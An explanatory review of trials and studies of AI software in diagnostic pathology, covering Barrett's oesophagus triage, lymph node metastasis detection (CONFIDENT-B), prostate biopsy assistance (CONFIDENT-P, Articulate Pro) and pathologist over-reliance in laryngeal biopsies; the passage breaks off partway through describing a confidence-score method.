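To reduce the workload, a laboratory has to let some cases skip the pathologist. Researchers in Cambridge proposed this for samples from the Cytosponge, a small sponge in a capsule on a string. The patient swallows it, the capsule dissolves, and the sponge collects cells from the oesophagus as a nurse pulls it out. Pathologists examine the cells for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining that can lead to cancer. The hallmark of Barrett's is the goblet cell, which a stain called TFF3 turns brown.

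Gehrung and colleagues (2021) sort samples into eight categories in *Triage-driven diagnosis of Barrett's esophagus for early detection of esophageal adenocarcinoma*. The category depends on whether the finding is positive or negative and on how confident the software is (Hunter, Hindocha and Lee, 2022, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis*). Software alone would handle five of the eight categories, and pathologists would review the rest.

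The University of Cambridge gives the results for three ways of working:

| Who reviews the samples | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathologists only | 82% | 93% |
| Software only | 73% | 93% |
| Software for five categories, pathologists for three | 83% | 93% |

The mixed scheme matched the pathologists because they still saw the samples that were difficult for the software. On samples from 1,519 other patients, it would have cut their workload by an estimated 57%.

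Bouzid, Sharma and colleagues (2024) later proposed, in *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning*, that a pathologist review a sample only if at least one of two models classified it as positive. They trained one model on H&E slides and the other on TFF3 slides. An estimated 48% of samples would need review. Bouzid and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, the test company Cyted and a Cambridge hospital, report 100% sensitivity and specificity for this workflow. The specificity had to be 100%, because a pathologist checks every positive and the pathologists' own readings served as the correct answers. The sensitivity is more informative, but it is based on 87 patients with Barrett's.

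Both schemes were simulated on samples that pathologists had already read. Like automated cervical screening, they look for a narrow range of changes, but even in these samples pathologists check the H&E slide for abnormal cells as well as goblet cells. If no pathologist sees a sample, something else has to check for abnormal cells.

### What an anomaly score would change

Mayall and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier had no label for lymphoma, and add that rare conditions are, taken together, quite common in bowel biopsies. An anomaly detector would prioritise different cases from the classifier.

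| Finding | Classifiers in Wales and Taunton | Berlin and Munich anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stomach carcinoma | Flagged in Wales | Usually scores high |
| Melanoma in the stomach | No alert of its own in Wales | Scored high in Berlin |
| Lymphoma in the colon | No label in Taunton | Counts as an anomaly |
| Colitis | Goes first in Taunton | Counts as an anomaly, but some types score low |
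| Low-grade adenoma in the colon | Goes first in Taunton | Scores low by design |
| Intestinal metaplasia in the stomach | Flagged in Wales | Uncertain, because it is common in gastritis but resembles small intestine |

In Taunton, 40 of the 59 cases of neoplasia or inflammation in the AI group were adenomas. An anomaly score would have left most of these adenomas at the back of the queue, so it could not simply replace the classifier.

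An anomaly score can also rank every case instead of dividing the queue in two. Suppose the 10 important cases in the queue of 100 are rare findings, and the detector has the AUROC of 95% it reached on Berlin's stomach biopsies. On average, each rare finding would have 4.5 ordinary cases and 4.5 other rare findings ahead of it and would wait 0.45 days. The wait was 0.7 days for the ten cancers in the earlier example, though the two tools detect different things.

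With a full ranking, a tumour that scores just below the top group is read next, whereas a yes-or-no flag would return it to the order of arrival. But a disease that gets a low anomaly score, such as collagenous colitis, goes to the end of the queue and waits almost five days instead of about three. With new cases arriving all the time, it could wait much longer, so a laboratory would need to set a maximum wait regardless of score.

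Aslam and colleagues suggest combining classifiers for specific diseases with a general detector of abnormality, much as Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues do. A laboratory using both would have to decide whether to read an unnamed anomaly before or after a suspected carcinoma. Mastrianni and colleagues compared reading all flagged cases in order of arrival with ranking them by urgency. Ranking generally saved more time for patients with the most urgent condition but delayed those with other time-sensitive conditions. Many anomalies are harmless, so putting suspected carcinomas first seems sensible, but a lymphoma flagged only as unusual would then wait behind every false carcinoma alert.

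## Highlighted metastases in lymph nodes: the CONFIDENT-B trial

CONFIDENT-B tested how highlighting tissue changes a pathologist's reading in routine work. At University Medical Center (UMC) Utrecht in the Netherlands, pathologists searched lymph nodes for breast cancer while a supervised classifier outlined suspicious areas. With the software's help, they used fewer stains on nodes that contained tumour and finished sooner. They still stained every node that looked negative, and found deposits they had missed even with the software.

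### Looking for a few cells in a lymph node

Breast cancer usually spreads first to the sentinel lymph node. Surgeons often remove this node along with the tumour, and a pathologist searches it for cancer. A deposit more than 2 millimetres across is a macrometastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 millimetres is a micrometastasis, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. Doctors disagree about how much isolated tumour cells matter, and a node that contains only these cells does not count as positive in cancer staging, according to *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*.

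If the pathologist sees no tumour on the H&E slides, the laboratory adds IHC with an antibody that colours tumour cells. UMC Utrecht puts the cost at about €25 per section, with at least five sections per node. About two-thirds of patients have no metastases, so most of this staining finds nothing. Flach, Fransen and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* that the hospital had spent more than €13,000 on IHC to find nine metastases in 95 sentinel nodes. Cancer specialists considered six of the nine clinically irrelevant.

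### Red, orange and yellow outlines

CONFIDENT-B used the Metastasis Detection app from the Danish company Visiopharm. *AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Visiopharm trained the app on lymph node metastases from breast and colon cancer, with 300 cases of each. The app analyses each H&E slide right after scanning and outlines suspicious areas in red, orange or yellow, which correspond to cut-offs of 95%, 80% and 50% on the network's probability output.

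Pathologists can have many outlines to check. Baeten, Hoogendam and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer*, ran the app on nodes from 21 women with cervical cancer. It drew a median of 81 outlines per patient, excluding slides of tissue frozen during surgery, though many were clustered together. One macrometastasis had only a yellow, low-suspicion outline, so a pathologist can't safely skip those.

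Carmen van Dooijeweert, who led CONFIDENT-B, says the app recognises anything that doesn't belong in a lymph node. That makes it sound like an anomaly detector, and it does recognise some cancers that it never trained on. Baeten and colleagues found that it marked all 25 nodes with metastases visible on H&E. But a lymph node consists mostly of similar-looking immune cells, so a carcinoma from almost any organ stands out. Normal tissue varies much more in stomach and colon biopsies, so the app's success in nodes is weak evidence about how well an anomaly detector would highlight disease in those biopsies.

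### Alternating fortnights

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024), by van Dooijeweert and colleagues, reports the trial's results. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the researchers enrolled 190 consecutive specimens. Pathologists read 100 of them with AI and 90 without, switching every two weeks. In the AI periods they used a concurrent read, meaning the outlines were visible from the start.

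Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues explain in *CONFIDENT-trial protocol* that switching the software on and off from case to case would have been impractical. The hospital's pathologists work to weekly schedules, so alternating periods also spread the same readers across both groups. However, the readers knew which group they were in, and the design did not guarantee that the two groups would receive similar cases. The researchers registered the trial in May 2023, eight months after enrolment began, according to ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023). Earlier registration would have been better evidence that they chose the outcomes before seeing any results.

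### Fewer stains on positive nodes

Among the 59 of 190 specimens that contained tumour, IHC use was about a third lower with AI (adjusted relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.347 to 0.878). A pathologist who recognises tumour on H&E usually doesn't need an IHC stain, so finding more deposits by eye saves money. There was no such saving on specimens without tumour, because the laboratory stained them in both groups. The trial saved about €3,000, the price of roughly 120 stained sections.

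The average time per specimen was 3 minutes 45 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without, according to Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI*, a report from a 2023 conference. The protocol called for timing only at intervals, because timing every case for months was not feasible.

Targeted Oncology also gives the percentage of deposits of each size that pathologists found on H&E, before any IHC. It doesn't give the counts, but only one set of counts fits these percentages, the reported NPVs and the total of 59 positive specimens.

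| Largest deposit | Found without AI | Found with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 (0%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) |
| All sizes | 19 of 34 (56%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

Overall sensitivity hardly differs because the AI group happened to have far fewer macrometastases, which are the easiest to find. If both groups had the same mix of sizes, these rates would give an overall sensitivity of about 70% with AI and 47% without. The comparison by size is fairer, but the difference at each size is only a few specimens and could easily be due to chance.

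This imbalance also affects the main result. If the pathologists had used IHC only on deposits they missed on H&E, they would have stained 10 of 25 positive specimens when assisted by AI and 15 of 34 when not, an unadjusted relative risk of 0.91. They could also order IHC when in doubt, so the actual unadjusted figure may be different. Still, much of the reported reduction probably depends on the statistical adjustment, which is reasonable but relies heavily on a small trial.

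### What the stain catches

Pathologists using AI classed 85 specimens as negative on H&E, but IHC revealed tumour in 10 of them. According to the table, two had micrometastases and eight had isolated tumour cells. These numbers are hard to reconcile with UMC Utrecht's statement that the extra staining showed the AI had done its work correctly. IHC protected the patients because it depends on neither the software nor the pathologist's first reading, so it can still stain tumour cells that both missed.

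Some of these misses may have been unavoidable on H&E. In two of the cervical cancer nodes that Baeten and colleagues studied, the tumour was present only in the deeper sections cut for IHC, so no software could have found it on the original slides. Dropping IHC can therefore also mean examining less of the node.

A hospital that wants larger savings will be tempted to stain fewer nodes. Targeted Oncology reports projected savings of €1,500 to €3,000 per 100 nodes in one future scenario and €7,500 to €12,500 in another. At €25 a section and five sections a node, staining 100 nodes costs €12,500, so reaching the top of the higher range would mean staining hardly any nodes.

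Leaving the 85 apparently negative specimens unstained would have saved at least €10,600, but the hospital would have missed all ten deposits. Missing the isolated tumour cells in eight patients might have done little harm. Flach, Fransen and colleagues report that cancer specialists consider such cells irrelevant to treatment unless the patient had drug treatment before surgery. Missing the two micrometastases would have been more serious, because nodes with micrometastases count as positive. The AI group had only ten micrometastases, so the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 3% to 56%, and the app's users elsewhere might miss a much larger or smaller share.

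The pathologists also knew that a stain would follow any negative reading, so they may have searched the H&E slides less carefully. If so, dropping the stain would look more dangerous than it is. However, without the stain, the hospital could no longer measure how many deposits pathologists miss. If a software update or a new scanner made the app worse, nobody would notice the extra misses. Staining a random sample of negative nodes would preserve some of this information and cost less than staining them all.

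Vazzano and colleagues' study also suggests that the app is a poor substitute for IHC. Five pathologists and a trainee examined 172 lymph node slides containing many types of cancer. They read each slide on H&E alone, then with the app, then with IHC, with at least two weeks between rounds.

| Method | Average sensitivity | Average time per slide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H&E alone | 88.7% | 54.7 seconds |
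| H&E with the app | 89.1% | 42.1 seconds |
| H&E with IHC | 95.4% | 26.2 seconds |

Vazzano and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between the app and IHC (*p* = 0.094 after correcting for three comparisons). With only six readers, however, the exact version of their test cannot give a lower corrected value, and it gives this one only when every reader does better with the same method. All six therefore appear to have found more metastases with IHC than with the app. They also read the IHC slides fastest, so a laboratory that replaces the stain with software saves on staining but may need more of its pathologists' time.

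CONFIDENT-B used stains to check for missed metastases, but did not require one when a pathologist confidently reported a metastasis on H&E. If a red outline led the pathologist to mistake harmless cells for cancer, the error could go uncorrected, and the trial would count the case as a saved stain. According to the trial's ISRCTN entry, the design made it impossible to calculate specificity.

The results of an anomaly detector for stomach biopsies would be harder to check. Breast cancer cells nearly always contain cytokeratin, the protein that revealed the missed cancer in Wales, and lymphocytes do not, so one antibody stain is enough to check a whole node. In the stomach, the same stain would also colour the normal lining, and it would miss most melanomas and lymphomas. An independent check on low-scoring biopsies would need several stains or a second pathologist.

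### Does faster reading mean less searching?

A retrospective study, *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency* (Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger time saving. It tested software from the American company Paige, another supervised classifier that highlights suspected metastases. Three pathologists each read 167 sentinel node slides twice, once with AI and once without, at least three weeks apart. Sixty-nine slides contained metastases, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. With AI, the average reading time fell from 129 seconds to 58. For two of the three pathologists, sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 93.5%.

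Some of the time savings are harmless, because a pathologist who goes straight to an outlined macrometastasis doesn't need to search the rest of the slide to know that the node is positive. On a benign slide there is no tumour to find, so the pathologist spends most of the time searching and dismissing false marks. Retamero and colleagues report time savings on benign slides too, which suggests that the pathologists searched less, or at least faster, when the software had marked little or nothing.

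UMC Utrecht's *AI helps to find breast cancer metastases faster* presents it as a benefit that pathologists can concentrate on the outlined spots and "no longer need to look closely at the entire tissue piece". That is safe as long as the software outlines every metastasis. Paige reports an NPV of 94.9% for its software alone, so about one in 20 slides it classed as negative contained a metastasis. A pathologist who searches only the outlined tissue would miss these.

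Neither study measured how much pathologists searched outside the highlighted areas. Retamero and colleagues recorded diagnoses and times, and the planned outcomes of CONFIDENT-B also included IHC use, confidence and a questionnaire. The hospital already had a way to record where pathologists looked. Flach, Fransen and colleagues describe a feature of its slide viewer that tracks which tissue a pathologist has viewed and at what magnification, so that no area goes unexamined. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* proposes using such records to measure how AI changes search patterns.

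In a small Swedish study, *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026) timed two pathologists on 29 slides. On the ten slides without metastases, one pathologist's median time fell from 88 seconds to 6 with the software, and the other's fell from 49 to 11. Six seconds is hardly enough to examine a whole slide at high magnification, so the first pathologist probably relied on the software to locate any tumour. Both pathologists diagnosed every slide correctly, but the software had missed no metastases, so the study contained no case in which less searching could have caused an error.

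To measure this risk, researchers would need slides with deposits that the software had failed to mark, and would have to compare how often pathologists found them with and without its output. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026), a study of another lymph node classifier by its developers, reports that assistance raised pathologists' overall sensitivity for micrometastases from 78% to 85%. Pathologists could still have missed more of the unmarked deposits, if the software helped often enough elsewhere. An anomaly heatmap could likewise raise overall sensitivity while causing pathologists to miss more of the deposits it leaves unmarked.

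### The sister trial in prostate biopsies

The same hospital tested Paige's prostate cancer detector in CONFIDENT-P, which also alternated between periods with and without AI. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports on 237 slides from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. The relative risk of IHC use per detected cancer was 0.55 for patients (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 for slides (0.29 to 0.52). The trial saved €1,700 on stains. ISRCTN lists Paige among the funders of the CONFIDENT trials, though the protocol denied the company access to the data.

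The two groups followed different staining rules, which makes this result hard to interpret. The laboratory routinely stained every case read without AI, while pathologists using AI ordered IHC only if they saw no cancer or were unsure. Pathologists without AI would also have used less IHC under that rule, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the new policy. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* also found reduced IHC use with AI at three English centres.

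CONFIDENT-P did not reproduce the time saving seen in lymph nodes. The median reading time per H&E slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the pathologists reported confidence or high confidence in 80% of their diagnoses with AI, compared with 56% without it.

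## AI as second and concurrent reader of prostate biopsies: the Articulate Pro study

Articulate Pro tested Paige Prostate, the supervised classifier from CONFIDENT-P, first as a second reader and then as a concurrent one. Specialist pathologists at three hospitals in England used it on routine biopsies. In the second-read phase, pathologists changed 5.4% of reports after seeing the AI output. With concurrent reading, they ordered fewer stains at all three hospitals, and one hospital issued its reports about 30 hours sooner.

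### What Paige Prostate displays

A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy looks for cancer in a dozen or more thin cores of tissue and grades any they find. The grade depends on how far the cancer's glands have lost their normal structure. It runs from Grade Group 1, the least aggressive, to Grade Group 5. Men with low-grade cancer can often choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and postpone or avoid surgery and radiotherapy.

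Paige's detection module labels each H&E slide as suspicious or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it puts a crosshair on the spot with the strongest evidence of cancer, and a tissue map fades out everything the module classifies as benign. A grading module then suggests a grade and measures the tumour. If the detection module finds nothing, the pathologist sees only a message that no suspicious tissue was detected, according to Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*. Paige trained the detection module on slides from a New York cancer hospital, using only the diagnosis in each pathology report as the label, without tumour outlines.

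The crosshair sometimes lands in the wrong place. On one slide from the project, it marked benign tissue while the cancer, 0.6 millimetres long, lay elsewhere. The tissue map showed the cancer, along with some benign tissue. In an earlier study of the software without the map, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing the crosshair on benign tissue, even though the software had correctly labelled the slide as suspicious. Jia and colleagues rate the risk from a misplaced crosshair as minor now that the map exists, but say they would have to revise this rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

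### Two ways of reading, four phases

The study covered 1,613 cases over about two years from June 2022, 1,049 of them read with AI. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026, labels the hospitals A, B and C without identifying which is which.

| Phase | Use of the AI | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 564 |
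| 2 | Second read, pilot | 59 |
| 3 | Second read, full study | 386 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 604 |

In phase 3, the pathologist had to complete the diagnosis, including any extra stains, deeper cuts or second opinions, and lock it in the study's software before seeing the AI output. If the AI output differed from the diagnosis on the presence of cancer or its grade, the case needed a further stain or another pathologist's opinion before the report went out. The researchers ignored differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect treatment. Site C stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and extra checks took too long, and the researchers counted those cases as part of the pilot.

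In this procedure, the same pathologist diagnoses each patient before and after seeing the AI output, so researchers can see what changed. In the concurrent reads of phase 4, pathologists could open the output at any time and gave only one diagnosis, so there was no record of what they would have diagnosed without it. The researchers could only compare these patients with the different patients in phase 1.

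They found no statistically significant difference between those two groups in the mix of diagnoses or grades, but this is weak evidence that the AI didn't change individual diagnoses. In the second-read phase, 12 grades went up and seven went down, so most of the changes would have cancelled out in a comparison of averages. Two benign diagnoses also became more serious, but two cases in 386 are far too few to cause a detectable difference between groups of this size.

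The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised the detection module only as a second reader, whereas the UK approval covers both second and concurrent reads. To measure how often the software changes diagnoses, a hospital would have to begin with second reads, even if it plans to use concurrent ones.

The UK government funded the study. Paige helped with the funding application, study design and writing, and two of the paper's authors worked for the company during the study. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* states that Paige took no part in analysing the data. According to ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), the researchers registered the study about four months after the planned start of enrolment. The main outcome, changes to reports and treatment, is the same in the registration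 and the paper.

### Twenty-one changed reports

The protocol required an extra check in 142 of the 386 second-read cases, and pathologists chose to check 16 more. They changed the report in 21 cases, or one for every seven or eight checks. Nineteen of these changes were to the grade, and the other two revised a benign diagnosis to cancer or suspected cancer.

The final grade matched the AI's in only nine of the 19 regraded cases. In seven, it moved in the direction the AI suggested but to a different grade. In two, it moved the opposite way. In the last case, a second pathologist changed the original grade even though the AI had agreed with it.

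The software therefore mostly prompted pathologists to ask a colleague. Grading is subjective, and when the study's pathologists graded the same set of cases beforehand, their agreement was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the hospitals had sent 158 randomly chosen cases for a second opinion, some grades would have changed too. The study had no such comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 19 changes depended on the AI picking the right cases. Site B already has a second pathologist report every case, and might have made some of its nine changes without the software.

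Panels of pathologists and cancer doctors at the two hospitals judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment.

| Diagnosis before AI | Final diagnosis | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Active surveillance became an option |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment became more likely |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Active surveillance was no longer an option |
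| Benign | Grade Group 1 cancer | The patient went on to active surveillance |
| Benign | Suspicious but inconclusive | Doctors would be quicker to repeat the biopsy |

The first patient chose hormones and radiotherapy although surveillance was an option. Five cases in 386 is 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 3%.

The researchers estimate that using the AI across the UK could lead to 3,000 to 5,000 "optimised" reports a year. This assumes that every change was an improvement. Many probably were, since a second specialist had looked at the case. But that specialist knew the first pathologist's opinion and the AI's output, and no independent panel established the correct diagnosis. However, non-specialists read most prostate biopsies in the UK, and they may benefit more from the software than the specialists in this study did.

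### The stain request that waited for the AI

The benign diagnosis that became cancer is limited evidence of the software's benefit, because the pathologist had already noticed the tiny group of glands. The pathologist thought it was probably benign and considered ordering IHC to make sure, but knew that the AI would check the slide next. The pathologist therefore locked in a benign diagnosis without ordering the stain, expecting the AI to flag the glands if they needed one. The AI did flag them, the laboratory stained the tissue, and the final report was Grade Group 1 cancer.

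The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, the announcement of the results, credits the AI with identifying suspicious areas that were difficult to spot. But in this case the pathologist had spotted the area, and the researchers acknowledge that the pathologist would have requested the stain without the AI. This change, one of the five that could have affected treatment, was therefore probably not a benefit of the AI.

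It also shows how a second read can cause harm. If the AI had missed the spot, the patient would probably have received a benign report, whereas a laboratory without the software would have done the stain. The protocol required pathologists to finish all extra work before looking at the AI's output, but this pathologist relied on the AI before seeing its output. A diagnosis locked in phase 3 is therefore not quite the same as one made without AI.

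Knowing that the AI would check their work could also have made pathologists more careful. At site A, they put 9.2% of cases in the suspicious but inconclusive category during the second-read phase, compared with 5.9% before the AI was introduced. The researchers suggest that pathologists may have been overthinking cases so that the AI wouldn't find something they had missed, but note that the difference could be random. More careful reading would make the AI's contribution look smaller than it is, while holding back stains would make it look larger.

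A pathologist using an anomaly detector might well hold off on ordering stains in the same way, because they would also be expecting another check. For example, a pathologist who is unsure about a few odd cells in a stomach biopsy might wait for the anomaly score before ordering IHC. A small group of cells barely raises the slide score, so the pathologist might then decide not to order the stain.

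### Fewer stains at every hospital

Pathologists ordered IHC less often with concurrent AI than at baseline.

| Site | Cases with IHC, no AI | Cases with IHC, concurrent AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) |
| B | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| C | 50 of 125 (40.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |

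The odds are the number of cases with a stain divided by the number without. At site A they fell from 118/185, or 0.64, to 81/255, or 0.32, which gives an odds ratio of 0.50. The share of cases with a stain fell by about 38% there, less than the odds, and by 45% and 48% at the other two sites. The odds ratios in the table also account for differences in the mix of diagnoses.

This is better evidence than the staining result from CONFIDENT-P, where the rules for ordering IHC differed between the two groups. Articulate Pro reports no major changes in laboratory processes between the phases, but other things did change. At site C, two of the four pathologists in the concurrent phase had not taken part in the baseline phase, and the share of cases using one biopsy technique rose from 52% to 86%. But pathologists at all three hospitals ordered fewer stains, so local changes are less likely to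 explain the whole result.

The pathologists don't seem to have noticed much change. In a survey at the end of the study, only one of eight agreed that AI might reduce the number of IHC requests, and six were neutral. People can rely on a tool more than they realise, so counting their IHC requests is a better way to measure its effect than asking them.

The researchers attribute the reduction to greater certainty. A pathologist may feel sure enough to skip the stain when the AI marks a spot they already think is cancer, or may decide that a doubtful spot is benign when the AI marks nothing. Skipping the stain in the second case carries more risk of missing cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) openly proposes doing this, with an AI model suggesting that the stain be left out on some slides that a pathologist finds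 ambiguous, and acknowledges that the thought of missing a cancer because of AI advice is "naturally frightening".

The IHC figures for Articulate Pro don't separate these two kinds of saving, and the study did not follow patients for long enough to reveal cancers that a stain would have caught. Jia and colleagues list IHC among the safeguards against cancers that the AI misses. If pathologists don't order the stain because the AI hasn't flagged the slide, that safeguard is weakest when the AI has missed a cancer.

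### Faster reports at one hospital

Turnaround runs from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report. The changes below are adjusted for the mix of diagnoses.

| Site | Average, no AI | Average, concurrent AI | Adjusted change (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 163.4 hours | 130.6 hours | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| B | 134.4 hours | 140.1 hours | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) |
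| C | 302.7 hours | 274.3 hours | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

Only the change at site A was statistically significant. The reduction at site C was almost as large, but the site had fewer cases and its turnaround times varied more. At site B, a colleague reports each case a second time, and the pathologist then finishes the report in time for a meeting where doctors discuss each patient. The researchers think this schedule largely determines the turnaround there, so faster reading would make little difference.

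Site A had the best-integrated system, with the AI opening directly from the laboratory's software. The same four pathologists read cases in both phases, and all four became faster. But the AI can't account for the whole 30-hour reduction, because about five of those hours were saved before cases reached a pathologist.

The remaining 25 hours or so are also hard to explain through the AI's direct effects. The share of cases with a stain request at site A fell by about 15 percentage points, so each avoided request would have had to save about a week to account for the whole reduction. Faster reading can't directly save a day per case, since reporting a prostate biopsy takes 20 minutes to somewhat more than an hour (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*). Most of the turnaround must be waiting. Quicker reading could shorten the queue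 and so save far more than the reading time, but a quieter period or less staff leave would have the same effect. To tell these apart, the hospital would have to alternate between periods with and without AI, as CONFIDENT-B did.

### Confidence in an unflagged case

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. They ranked the AI as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing, ahead of supporting a cancer diagnosis. All eight were confident that unflagged tissue would usually be benign or at most contain PIN, a precancerous change that the study grouped with benign findings. They also all agreed that the AI did not generally miss suspicious areas, and wanted to keep using it. The researchers describe the group as self-selected, experienced and interested in AI, so other pathologists might be more sceptical, or less able to tell when the software is wrong.

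This confidence sits oddly beside the NPV, calculated here for whole cases instead of single slides.

| Phase and site | Cases without a flag | Inconclusive (ASAP) | Cancer | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second read, A | 30 | 7 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Second read, B | 24 | 2 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Concurrent read, A | 62 | 2 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Concurrent read, B | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Concurrent read, C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 86.7% |

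In the second-read phase, 11 of the unflagged cases (about one in five) were not benign. Nine of the 11 were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a category pathologists use when a small group of glands looks suspicious but doesn't show enough to confirm cancer. Patients with ASAP then have another biopsy or closer monitoring.

ASAP has no clear criteria, and pathologists often disagree about it. Paige did not train the software to recognise it as a separate category. When the AI doesn't flag an ASAP case, it may have missed a cancer, or the tissue may have been benign. Repeat biopsies could help show which, but the study doesn't report any for these patients. Developers can choose to have the software flag ASAP. Saraf and colleagues, for example, labelled it as cancer when training another prostate classifier, and accepted that this might produce more false alarms.

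The pathologists' confidence looks largely justified for definite cancer, which was present in only two of the 174 unflagged cases across both phases. The NPV was low partly because 83% of the second-read cases were cancer or ASAP. If half had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an NPV of about 95%.

Pathologists need reassurance more when they are unsure than when tissue is obviously benign, but the AI was much less reliable on the cases they found inconclusive. In the second-read phase, it left nine of 28 ASAP cases unflagged, compared with two of 293 cancers. A pathologist who has learned from hundreds of easy cases that an unflagged slide is benign could therefore trust the software too much on a difficult one.

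A low score from an anomaly detector would mean that the tissue looks ordinary, which could include cancer. About three-quarters of the Articulate Pro cases contained cancer, so a prostate detector that treated all common findings as ordinary, as the Berlin and Munich detector mostly does, would give typical prostate cancer a low score. Pathologists used to classifiers like Paige Prostate might easily read that score as "benign".

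The higher NPVs in the concurrent phase don't necessarily mean the software had become more accurate. As in Taunton, the pathologists whose reports served as the correct answers could see the AI output while they read. If a pathologist calls a doubtful spot benign because the AI didn't flag the slide, the case counts as a success for the AI. The six unflagged ASAP cases in the concurrent phase show that pathologists sometimes disagreed with the AI.

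Specificity at site A also rose, from 59.0% in the second-read phase to 89.6% in the concurrent phase. The researchers think the most likely reason is the small number of benign cases, but the two confidence intervals at this site don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. The patients may have differed between phases, or the pathologists' diagnoses may have moved closer to the AI's. An expert panel that diagnosed the same cases without seeing the AI output could show how much of the improvement came from the pathologists agreeing with the software.

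## Missed carcinomas with AI assistance: the laryngeal biopsy experiment

Unlike Articulate Pro, an experiment on biopsies from the larynx (the voice box) can give an idea of how often AI output makes a pathologist's diagnosis worse. Experts had settled the diagnosis of every slide beforehand, and each pathologist read every slide both with and without AI. With AI, the pathologists recognised more carcinomas overall. In five of the readings with AI, however, the AI's diagnosis was wrong and the pathologist missed a carcinoma they had recognised unaided.

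### Eight pathologists, 115 biopsies

The lining of the larynx can develop low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. The boundaries between these grades are blurred, and pathologists often disagree about them. IHC can't reveal a misread carcinoma here, as it can in a lymph node. Longer delays before diagnosis are associated with worse survival.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, tested a supervised classifier they had developed. They trained it on 1,949 slides from a Paris hospital, each labelled with the most severe lesion it contained. The classifier grades slides as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or carcinoma.

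Eight pathologists from different French hospitals, ranging from newly qualified doctors to head and neck specialists, each read 115 other biopsies from the same Paris hospital, once with AI and once without. The researchers randomized which reading came first for each pathologist, left at least two weeks between the two, and renamed the slides in between. Two other specialists had set the correct answers by grading every slide independently and then discussing those on which they disagreed.

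In the assisted reading, pathologists saw the AI's output while they examined the biopsy (a concurrent read). The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, a confidence score marked "high" or "low", and a heatmap that the pathologist could switch off. The heatmap was an attention map, with the highest-weighted tissue in red.

### How the confidence score works

For each of the four grades, the network estimates a risk *r*, which is higher the more costly it would be to choose that grade wrongly. The AI's diagnosis is the grade with the lowest risk. Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images*, describe how the software turns these risks into a confidence score:

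1. It converts the risks into probabilities that add up to 100%, using *pᵢ* = exp(−*rᵢ*) ÷ Σ exp(−*rⱼ*).
2. It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest.

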